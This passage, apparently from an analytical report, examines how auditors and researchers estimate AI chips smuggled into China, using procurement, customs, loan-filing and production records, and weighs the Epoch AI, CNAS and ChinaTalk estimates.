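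A count based on purchase records can therefore be too high if it includes tenders that never led to a purchase, or too low if purchases were unpublished or disguised. C4ADS's "at least 56" is a sound minimum for the chips named in the contracts it examined, but until someone confirms that the chips arrived, it is not a minimum for the number held. The best confirmation would be an acceptance report with serial numbers, signed on delivery.

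Nvidia says the quantities in these studies are trivial. Its spokesman John Rizzo told the New York Times that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than the procurement documents show. This is right about the largest training clusters, since 56 chips are less than 0.1% of such a system. But more hardware may have got through than the documents show, because published tenders are a poor sample of what China buys. Epoch AI bases its estimate of all smuggling on indictments and investigative reporting instead. Small purchases can matter too. One military cybersecurity unit wanted A100 servers to run a password-cracking program, which does not require 100,000 chips.

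Tax records revealed a much larger transaction than any of the university contracts. Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents out AI servers, disclosed invoices for the sale of 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to its Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million in May and June 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that the invoices came from China's tax administration and that every chip these servers could contain was under US export controls. If each server held eight accelerators, the total would be nearly 2,500, or 44 times the number in the C4ADS study.

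But invoices between two parts of one company do not show where the servers came from. Super Micro and Dell say they have no record of selling to Sharetronic, and Sharetronic says it bought through legal channels, according to Particle.news' *Shenzhen AI Firm Discloses $92 Million in Servers With Banned Nvidia Chips*. The manufacturers' statement and the invoices can both be accurate if the servers passed through a distributor or reseller first. With the serial numbers, Super Micro and Dell could look up which customers they sold the servers to.

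### The rack in Shanghai

That kind of search succeeded for one rack in November 2026. Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank, offering computing equipment as collateral. The bank's filings that month described a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra accelerators, and gave its serial number. Shipping this model to China requires a US licence. The rack was installed at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

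Alice Huang founded Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials are investigating over suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg has no evidence that the company itself diverted Nvidia hardware to the site.

Bloomberg's reporters looked up the serial number in a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer and a model name that matched Gigabyte's version of the rack. They sent the number to Gigabyte and asked who had bought the machine and when, but the company declined to answer, citing its policy.

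After Bloomberg published the story on 27 November, Gigabyte checked its records. Three days later its spokesman, Vincent Liu, said the number matched a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, a Reuters report, adds that Gigabyte believed it had since sent the same customer further small shipments. Gigabyte had required a written assurance against diversion. Gigabyte would not name the customer, but Liu said it was not among the Southeast Asian firms Washington had blacklisted the week before, according to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026).

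Gigabyte described the rack as a sample machine and said it had obtained an export permit before shipping it. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) notes that the company has not published the permit, so outsiders have only its word for this. If Gigabyte's account is true, a documentation check would have found a permit, a known customer, a signed promise and a delivery to the right country. It would have passed the shipment, because whatever went wrong happened after the last document in Gigabyte's files.

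The evidence is stronger for some steps of the route than for others. The warranty database ties the serial number to Gigabyte independently of anything the company says. The sale to Malaysia rests on Gigabyte's account, which is fairly credible because the admission was embarrassing. How the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai is unknown. Liu also told reporters that a serial number in a Shanghai filing did not prove that the machine was in Shanghai, and he raised the possibility of forgery. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a dishonest borrower could indeed copy the number from a machine elsewhere. The simplest test would be to ask the Malaysian customer to produce the rack, which should be easy to find because it weighs more than 1.5 tonnes.

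The reporters learned much less about the servers of a second company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan. The company disclosed that it had 32 servers with H200s there, which at eight chips each would be 256 accelerators, more than three times as many as in the rack. The model names began with Gigabyte's prefix, but the documents gave no serial numbers, so Gigabyte could not look up the first buyers in the same way.

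Another lead came from customs data on an $11 million air shipment that Kezhan received from Malaysia in May 2025. It was declared as "storage chassis", the casing for a storage server, but the product code was for computing servers and the price was $264,108 a unit. Bloomberg judged that price too high for a storage chassis but within the range for servers with Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. At that price, the shipment would have held about 42 units. An auditor could search a customs database for similar mismatches without already suspecting a particular company, although a mismatch doesn't prove what was in the boxes.

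C4ADS similarly used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Earlier, working with the New York Times, C4ADS (2024) found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import from Taiwan servers marked as containing restricted chips. The company also sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. Trade data can therefore cover the middle of the route, which tenders leave out, as long as the description, code or price on the customs form is accurate.

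### Equipment pledged for loans

In the same week, Reuters also reported on dozens of filings in a Chinese central-bank registry of equipment used to secure loans and leases. Companies linked to Alice Huang had listed up to 764 AI servers and modules, valued at $270 million, and another $31 million of networking equipment. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China* breaks the 764 down into up to 512 servers in five leasing deals from 2024 and 252 "modules" pledged in April 2026. Most of the leasing deals placed the servers at the same Shanghai data centre, but the filings for the modules gave no location.

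Reuters cautioned that the records do not show that the servers contained prohibited chips, or how and when the equipment entered China. The values also describe the assets covered by each deal, which may not be separate purchases. A company that refinances a server could list it twice, so 764 is better read as an upper limit on the equipment in these filings. Serial numbers would again resolve this, because two entries for the same machine would have the same number.

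One entry describes 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, 1,024 in all, and a combined speed of "989 PFLOPs", or 989 million billion operations per second. That is about 966 trillion operations per second for each chip, close to the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion, so the chips were probably of the Hopper generation. They may still have been imported legally, because Nvidia could sell the H800, which has the same peak speed, in China until the autumn of 2023.

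The networking equipment is another lead. One inventory listed more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 network cards at the Shanghai site. Standard H100 servers have roughly one such card per accelerator, and the 512 leased servers would hold only about 4,100 accelerators if they had eight each. The excess warrants investigation, but it can't be used as a count of missing chips because the remaining cards may have been spares or served other machines.

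Loan records can be very informative because both parties have reasons to identify the equipment that are unrelated to export controls. The borrower wants the lender to value the equipment highly, so it has a reason to name the model if it is expensive. The lender wants a serial number and an address so that it can identify the equipment and seize it if the borrower stops paying. Insurance schedules, warranty claims and repair orders may be useful for the same reason.

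But loan filings cover only part of any stock of hardware. Those that Bloomberg reviewed list equipment pledged for loans, which is a small fraction of what a site designed for as many as 800,000 servers would need. A company that pays cash leaves no such record. The filings may also become less useful now that they are a well-known source, because borrowers can give the bank their serial numbers privately and leave them out of the public filing.

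Serial numbers make a lender's filing much more useful to an auditor. In the invented example, the operator's undeclared site holds 800 accelerators that appear in suppliers' records and 500 that do not. Suppose the operator borrows against 50 eight-chip servers there, or 400 accelerators. If the lender's filing gives only a model, a quantity and an address, the auditor learns where the second site is but nothing about the total stock, because all 400 accelerators could be among the 800 already in the suppliers' records. If the filing includes serial numbers, the auditor can look up each server in those records. If 30 servers match and 20 do not, at least 160 accelerators arrived through an untracked channel, and the auditor has to raise the book balance from 10,800 to 10,960. The filing provides no evidence of the other 340 unrecorded accelerators.

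## Reconciling independent records to find missing equipment

Gigabyte could trace the Shanghai rack because a borrower's filing gave its serial number. Most missing equipment leaves no such lead, and an auditor first has to notice that something is missing. Auditors usually do this by comparing the book balance with what the holder declares.

### The balance equation

The calculation fits on one line:

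book balance = opening stock + recorded arrivals − recorded departures

In the invented example, the operator's book balance is 0 + 11,000 − 200 = 10,800, which is 800 more than the 10,000 it declares. If an inspector also counts 9,900 units on the floor, the difference between the book balance and the count is 900, because the count also excludes the 100 units that left without paperwork.

The 500 units from the untracked channel don't affect either figure, because they are in neither the suppliers' records nor the declaration. Even if there were 5,000 of them, the difference would still be 800. It would change only if the operator honestly declared all 11,200 units, which would exceed the book balance by 400. A holder with more chips than its known suppliers delivered probably has another source, so auditors should investigate a surplus as carefully as a shortage.

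Reconciliation also depends on different people having made the records. If the operator filled in its declaration by copying its suppliers' invoices, the two would agree even if half the chips were missing. Records of arrivals are usually more reliable than records of departures, because the supplier and the carrier write the delivery papers, while the operator often writes its own departure records. The operator could hide the whole discrepancy of 800 units by claiming that it had retired 1,000 instead of 200. The best protection is to check that each departure appears as an arrival in someone else's records, such as a buyer's receipt or a recycler's log of serial numbers.

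### Innocent differences

At this point the auditor doesn't know that the 800 units are at a second site. Ordinary bookkeeping can produce a difference just as large:

| Cause | Effect on the difference | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping lag: the supplier books a sale before the chips arrive | Raises it until delivery | Carrier's tracking data, or the next month's balance |
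| Repairs: the supplier books a replacement as a new delivery, and nobody books the faulty unit's return | Raises it by one for every swap | Warranty records that pair the old and new serial numbers |
| Returns: the customer sends back an order, but the auditor has only the original invoice | Raises it permanently | Credit note and the supplier's warehouse receipt |
| Double counting: a server builder and a distributor both report the same delivery | Raises it permanently | Serial numbers |
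| A missing supplier's invoice | Lowers it | The data centre's intake record |

If the operator replaced 3% of its 11,000 units under warranty in a year and recorded the replacements badly, repairs alone would add 330 units to the difference.

Repeating the calculation every month helps to distinguish chips in transit from diverted ones. A shipment of 300 chips in transit on 31 December raises December's difference by 300 but should no longer affect January's. Diverted chips stay missing, and the difference grows if the diversion continues. A holder who reports the same chips as in transit for several months should be able to identify the carrier.

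Honest double counting can cause very large errors. Epoch AI keeps one database of AI chips sold and another of who owns them, and the totals should agree. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in the ownership data: it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other", so they were counted twice. The mistake added about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total, which is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The correction brought the two databases back into agreement.

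### What nuclear accounting adds

Nuclear inspectors use the same equation. They call the result material unaccounted for (MUF) and calculate it for each part of a plant over each accounting period:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

In a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never exactly zero, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and some material sticks to the pipes. Suppose a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements leave a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. If inspectors want false alarms in no more than 5% of years, they can raise an alarm only when the MUF exceeds about 130 kilograms, enough for about 16 bombs. Because annual accounting cannot detect a small theft, inspectors close the accounts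 more often and add cameras and seals.

Chips are easier to account for than material measured in bulk because they come in whole units. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero at a nuclear facility that handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and any other result calls for an investigation. Somebody can miscount 10,800 accelerators, but a difference of 800 can't be attributed to measurement error.

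Chip auditors should therefore be wary of adopting the kind of percentage tolerance used at bulk nuclear plants. A rule that ignored differences below 5% would let this operator keep 540 accelerators off its declaration. It makes more sense to allow a set time for resolving differences. For example, an auditor could give the holder 30 days to match every serial number to a document.

Measurement error returns when an auditor has to infer the number of chips from servers or prices. The best-known reconciliation so far depends on such inferences.

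### Megaspeed's 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation, was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to estimate the company's purchases. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, from its founding in 2023 to November 2025.

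*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites in late 2025 at the US government's request. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips, leaving about 50,000, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) converts this gap to about 111,000 H100e, assuming 80% of the missing chips were B200s. The import figure is a minimum, so the gap could be larger.

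A later account of the same reporting describes the shortfall differently. According to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia told US officials that Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer chips through hardware partners than it actually had. A low count at the sites means that equipment is missing, whereas a low count of sales means that Nvidia didn't know how much its partners had sold. Either would be a serious failure, but only missing equipment suggests diversion.

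Nvidia's public statements have been consistently reassuring but lack numbers. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything in place. In December it said it had visited more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. Later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but Grunewald notes that it has not disclosed how many it found in the extra warehouses. In an interview on 29 October 2026, quoted by The Straits Times, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "We’ve studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one."

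Some evidence is hard to reconcile with that. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but that two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy. Huang also told senators on 3 December 2026 that some chips at Megaspeed had still been in boxes, and that Nvidia's staff had the impression Megaspeed did not want them to inspect some of those boxes. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list over this, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia: Tiada bukti cip ke M'sia dilencong ke China*. That was in June 2025, months before the count of 86,000, so Nvidia may have opened the boxes later. But a count of "deployments" could also leave out chips that nobody has installed.

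At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang could not have counted every chip because Megaspeed's chips were now turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The public evidence doesn't establish that the chips in Shanghai were Megaspeed's. Gigabyte traced the Shanghai rack to a Malaysian customer that it says is not one of the blacklisted companies, which include Megaspeed.

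Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that inspections and reviews by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. The US government nonetheless put the company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that the listed companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. The government can meet that standard without showing that any chips went to China. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but its joint statement with the Commerce Department in November announced no charges against Megaspeed, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor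 export violations*.

Several kinds of evidence could still provide an innocent explanation for the gap, including the date of the count. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025. If the total of 136,000 includes those chips and Nvidia had finished its first visits before they arrived, timing explains about a third of the gap. But the imports raise a different problem, because Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June. The Commerce Department has allowed Nvidia to send spare parts since then, but the imports were worth $787 million, which is a large amount for spare parts. Nvidia's own sales list might have shown no arrivals that month, which is a good reason to check it against customs data.

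Double counting may also explain part of the gap. The 136,000 combines two countries' imports, so a server that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia and then moved to Indonesia might appear twice. Repairs and lawful exports would explain more of the gap if they are documented. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary exported hardware it had imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. No public source gives a figure for departures, so outsiders can count only arrivals.

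The most convincing evidence would be a dated list of the serial numbers in the extra warehouses, matched to the manufacturers' shipping lists. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A census that starts from Megaspeed's own asset list would test whether the listed chips exist, but not whether the list is complete, so the firm should start from the import records.

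The reconciliation will also have to account for a good deal of equipment movement since 2025, including new imports. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended its contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, that is enough power for roughly 55,000 accelerators. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary still importing Nvidia hardware in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Gigabyte traces Nvidia AI servers found in China to Malaysian customer*.

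### Two countries' records of the same trade

Customs data can also be reconciled without information about individual companies, because the exporting and importing countries each record the same shipment. Economists call this a mirror comparison. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips.

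Smuggling would explain the direction of the gap. A company that sends restricted chips out of Malaysia has good reason to misstate their destination. Its customer in China can buy them legally, so it has less reason to lie. Shanghai Kezhan's shipment from Malaysia cost $264,108 a unit. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy about 12,000 servers, or 97,000 accelerators at eight per server.

But mirror gaps often have duller causes:

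- Trade through a third port. China attributes imports to their country of origin. If a factory in Malaysia sells servers to a Hong Kong distributor, which sells them on to Shanghai, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, notes that trade through Hong Kong has traditionally pushed US imports above China's reported exports.
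- Different product codes. One country may classify a machine as a server and the other as a storage unit or a part.
- Valuation and timing. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Neither is likely to turn $0.6 billion into $3.8 billion over two years.

The most serious alternative explanation for the gap is trade through a third port, which an auditor can test. If Malaysian exports of servers to Hong Kong and Singapore exceed the imports those places recorded as staying there, the excess may account for the gap. Even then, a smuggler could have used the same route. The trade values also include servers without restricted chips, so the auditor would need weights, unit prices or product descriptions to identify them.

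A small gap does not guarantee honest trade either. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated a gap of only 1.3% between US and Chinese records of their trade over 2018–2024, but found a break in the pattern that this total does not show. Chips that smugglers hide from both customs services create no gap. Servers made in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia may not show up in this comparison either, because a truthful Chinese import form would list Taiwan as their origin.

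### Counting chips from the factory

Even smuggled chips were made in a factory, so an auditor can also start the balance with production. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the processors for Nvidia and for most of its American competitors. It also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of that memory.

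This gives the auditor two estimates of the same output. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a processor, and a factory makes many on each round wafer:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × share of dies that work ÷ dies per chip

finished chips = memory stacks used ÷ stacks per chip

An H100 has one processor die and five active memory stacks, and a wafer has room for about 60 of these dies. Suppose TSMC processes 10,000 wafers and 80% of the dies work. That should produce 480,000 chips, which need 2.4 million memory stacks. If the designer reports sales of only 450,000 chips, the auditor has to find the other 30,000, which may be in warehouses, in scrap or with an unreported buyer.

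The least reliable figure in this estimate is the share of working dies, which manufacturers guard closely and which changes as they improve the process. If it were 75% rather than 80%, the 10,000 wafers would yield 450,000 chips and nothing would be missing. This uncertainty leaves the auditor in much the same position as the inspectors at the plutonium plant. Memory stacks are a better check because they can be counted, although packaging ruins some of them. Once each finished chip has a serial number, the auditor can match individual chips across records instead of estimating totals.

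Production records have a large advantage over purchase records because they include the 500 units that the operator in the example bought through an untracked channel. If those chips came from a cooperating factory, its list contains 500 serial numbers that no holder has declared. The auditor would know that the chips exist, but not who has them. Because there are thousands of holders worldwide and many of them make mistakes, the auditor would need other evidence to trace those 500 to one operator.

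Factory-side records also help with chips that never reach the open market, such as Google's TPUs, which Broadcom ships. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI also uses customs and domestic production data to estimate where chips end up. Its sales figures come from largely different records, so a large disagreement between the two estimates would be worth investigating.

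Reconciling records depends on cooperation from a few companies, and even a cooperative manufacturer may not know its real customer. In 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B. His government sources said that Huawei had placed the orders through shell companies, so TSMC's records would have shown the correct production total under the wrong customer's name.

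Secret domestic production is a harder problem. A government that wants to hide chips can order its factories to keep production secret, and an auditor abroad will see neither the wafers nor the sales. The best remaining check is to track imported inputs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory. While Huawei depends on imported memory, the memory makers' deliveries set a rough upper limit on its output. This limit is only as accurate as the figures for smuggled and stockpiled memory, and it will no longer apply if Chinese companies learn to make enough memory themselves.

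### How suppliers' records exposed Iraq's biological weapons

This method's most notable success came from tracing Iraq's purchases of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow microbes. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its biological weapons, but Iraq admitted only to defensive research. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which ran the inspections, asked foreign governments and suppliers what they had sold to Iraq and learned of large shipments of growth media.

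UNSCOM reported to the Security Council in April 1995 that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988 and that inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes. Iraq said that it had bought the media for hospital laboratories and that much of the missing material had gone to regional hospitals and been lost in the unrest after the war. But its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the 1988 imports would have lasted them nearly two centuries. The packaging did not fit Iraq's explanation either. Hospitals buy growth media in small packs because it spoils after opening, but much of this had come in drums of 25 kilograms or more.

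On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, which suppliers' records had already exposed. It still denied having put them into weapons, and it took the defection in August of Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, to make it admit this too.

Inspectors had two advantages in Iraq that a chip auditor may lack. The Security Council had given them the right to demand an explanation, and the purchases were about 200 times what the stated use required. An operator that declares 10,000 accelerators and hides another 1,300 has only 13% more than it declared, which is much less conspicuous. The method is better suited to catching companies that have no plausible use for what they buy. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power,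 and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred.

Iraq never fully accounted for the growth media, and in 2003 American officials used estimates of how much anthrax Iraq could have made as part of their case for war. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpile. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological agents in 1991 and 1992, without keeping records that could prove it. Similarly, if an auditor can't account for 800 chips, they may have been scrapped without adequate records.

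## Estimating the equipment that no record shows

Reconciliation cannot reveal equipment that nobody recorded, such as the last 500 accelerators in the invented example. Researchers who study chip smuggling face the same problem on a national scale. They can document only a very low minimum, such as the 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found in half a year of Chinese contracts. To estimate the total, they have to assume how many chips are missing from the documents.

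### Epoch AI's two routes to a total

The most detailed public estimate comes from a model that Epoch AI released in April 2026, which covers chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, usually through a dealer. Epoch AI estimates the total twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale. The two results should roughly agree because they cover the same chips.

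The diversion estimate starts from a list of allegations in indictments and press investigations, excluding attempts known to have failed. The twelve cases range from a student with six A100s to the Super Micro indictment and total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power.

Epoch AI then corrects for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* describes, for example, a Taiwanese case in which prosecutors accuse nine people of illegally exporting 130 servers, of which 74 reached China. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also assumes that the reporting as a whole is about 80% accurate. Finally, it divides the result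 by the detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that has come to light. Its central value for this rate is about 25%.

A rough calculation uses the middle of each range. Three-quarters of Super Micro's 141,000 H100e, half of Megaspeed's 111,000 and all of the remaining 30,000 come to about 190,000. Taking 80% of that leaves about 153,000, and dividing by 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI instead uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every uncertain input and repeats the calculation many times. The simulation's median is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

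Epoch AI's resale estimate is the number of sellers in China multiplied by the number of chips each one sells. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024. For 2025, when fewer reports gave a number of sellers, it assumes between 20 and 200.

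Sales per seller are much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's usual range is 204 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 sellers sold 1,600 chips each, they would bring in 120,000 a year, but multiplying the extremes gives fewer than 8,000 chips at one end and 1.8 million at the other. For April to July 2025, Epoch AI allows for even larger sellers. The United States had just restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware during those months.

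The width of the range also depends on how sellers' volumes are related, and Epoch AI assumes that they differ but rise and fall together in good and bad years. Treating them as independent would make the total look far too certain, because high and low guesses would cancel out, while assuming that every seller sold the same unknown amount would make the range unrealistically wide. Epoch AI then scales the total up because it thinks that only about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

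Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. The resulting median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is closer to the resale figure, even though that figure had less weight. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and an extreme draw from either one pulls the average up.

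Averaging also narrows the interval, so the combined range starts at 290,000 even though each separate range extends lower. The narrower interval would be justified if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, but five of the named cases appear on both lists, and a handful of newspapers supplied much of the evidence for each. A more cautious reader could reasonably keep the wider range of 180,000 to 2.3 million.

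Even the narrower interval is too wide to show how important smuggling is. Epoch AI rounds the alleged diversions to 300,000 H100e and equates them to a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which implies a legitimate stock of about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then make up 19% of China's computing power at the bottom of the interval, 35% at the median and 57% at the top. Epoch AI was still giving the 660,000 figure in late November 2026.

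### How the detection rate drives the result

Suppose investigators have confirmed 200,000 smuggled units. The total depends on what share of the smuggling they think they have seen:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total | Units nobody has detected |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| 60% | 333,000 | 133,000 |
| 25% | 800,000 | 600,000 |
| 10% | 2 million | 1.8 million |

The evidence is the same in every row. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't confidently choose between such rates, and its April report gives the range as 10 to 80% in the main text but 10 to 60% in a note. This discrepancy affects only the low end of the total, which in this example is 250,000 at 80% and 333,000 at 60%. Lowering the bottom of the range from 10% to 5% would have a larger effect, raising the high end from 2 million to 4 million.

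Epoch AI based its central value on research into other offences, citing detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers financial crime a closer match than drug smuggling. It also argues that detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment, because catching a repeat offender once also exposes their earlier deals.

That argument is reasonable, but the comparison with tax is loose. A tax authority can demand records from the people it investigates, while BIS is far more limited. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, report that a single export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and that Chinese law and a bilateral agreement reportedly limit BIS's investigations inside China. Detection also depends partly on luck, as when the authorities in Taiwan came across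 the 130 servers during a drug investigation.

Two other problems would remain even with a perfect match. First, the rate for chips may differ from the rate for cases. If big schemes attract more attention, investigators could miss three-quarters of all schemes and still find most of the hardware. Second, years can pass between a shipment and an indictment, so a smaller share of 2025's smuggling than of 2024's had probably surfaced by April 2026.

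Keeping the detection rate fixed means treating every new discovery as evidence of more hidden chips. At 25%, another 1,000 confirmed units add 4,000 to the estimated total. But a large new case could equally mean that investigators have become better at finding smugglers, in which case the detection rate should go up and the total might barely change.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Other published estimates look similar to Epoch AI's. In a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Epoch AI gives their 90% interval as 20,000 to 800,000. In October 2023, the same two researchers had forecast a median of 12,500 chips for 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their estimate rose elevenfold once newspapers started to report large deals.

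The estimate is based on a model of two routes into China. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities of chips from resellers, and 38 to 150 sellers in China each sell 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the other, a cloud company in Southeast Asia acts as a front, buying tens of thousands of chips and passing many of them on. The model assigns only a 20% chance that both routes were in use during 2024, and a 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong.

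Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. Applying those averages to all the listings gives nearly 100,000 chips. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fake and the largest deals are unlikely to appear online. Several brokers could also be advertising the same chips.

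ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, tackled the wider question of all the computing power available to Chinese organisations. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the supply:

| Source of computing power | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
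| Total | about 2.8 million |

His 90% interval runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million. His estimate of the smuggled part combines the CNAS figure for 2024 with the result of his own simulation for 2025. That result rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Super Micro charges became public.

The next day ChinaTalk ran a companion article by Nick Corvino, who quoted the supply total as 2.7 million and estimated demand. Corvino calculated that serving China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other AI products would take 237,000 H100e running continuously. He assumed that chips installed for this work are in use 55% of the time, so China would need about 431,000. Another 128,000 for training brings the minimum to about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because others are in transit, newly installed or in reserve.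 Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives a total of 2.8 million.

The two writers did not compare results until they had finished, and ChinaTalk presents the match as a sign that they may be on the right track. The match is weaker support than it looks, because Corvino's range for his last assumption, the utilisation rate, is 10 to 30%, which produces totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e. The two totals may also cover different things, since Zakaria's includes more than a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, whereas Corvino describes his as China's chip stock. Without the rented chips, Zakaria's total is about 1.8 million, which Corvino's method would produce only with a utilisation rate of 31%, just outside his range.

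The smuggling estimates are much less independent of one another than the two ChinaTalk totals:

| Median estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 663,000 H100e |

(Medians from a simulation need not add up exactly.) ChinaTalk took its 2024 number from CNAS. Epoch AI took its number of sellers for 2024 and most of its sales volumes from CNAS. All three estimates relied on the same few newspaper investigations. If 40 of the Wall Street Journal's 70 distributors had nothing to sell, all three estimates would be too high.

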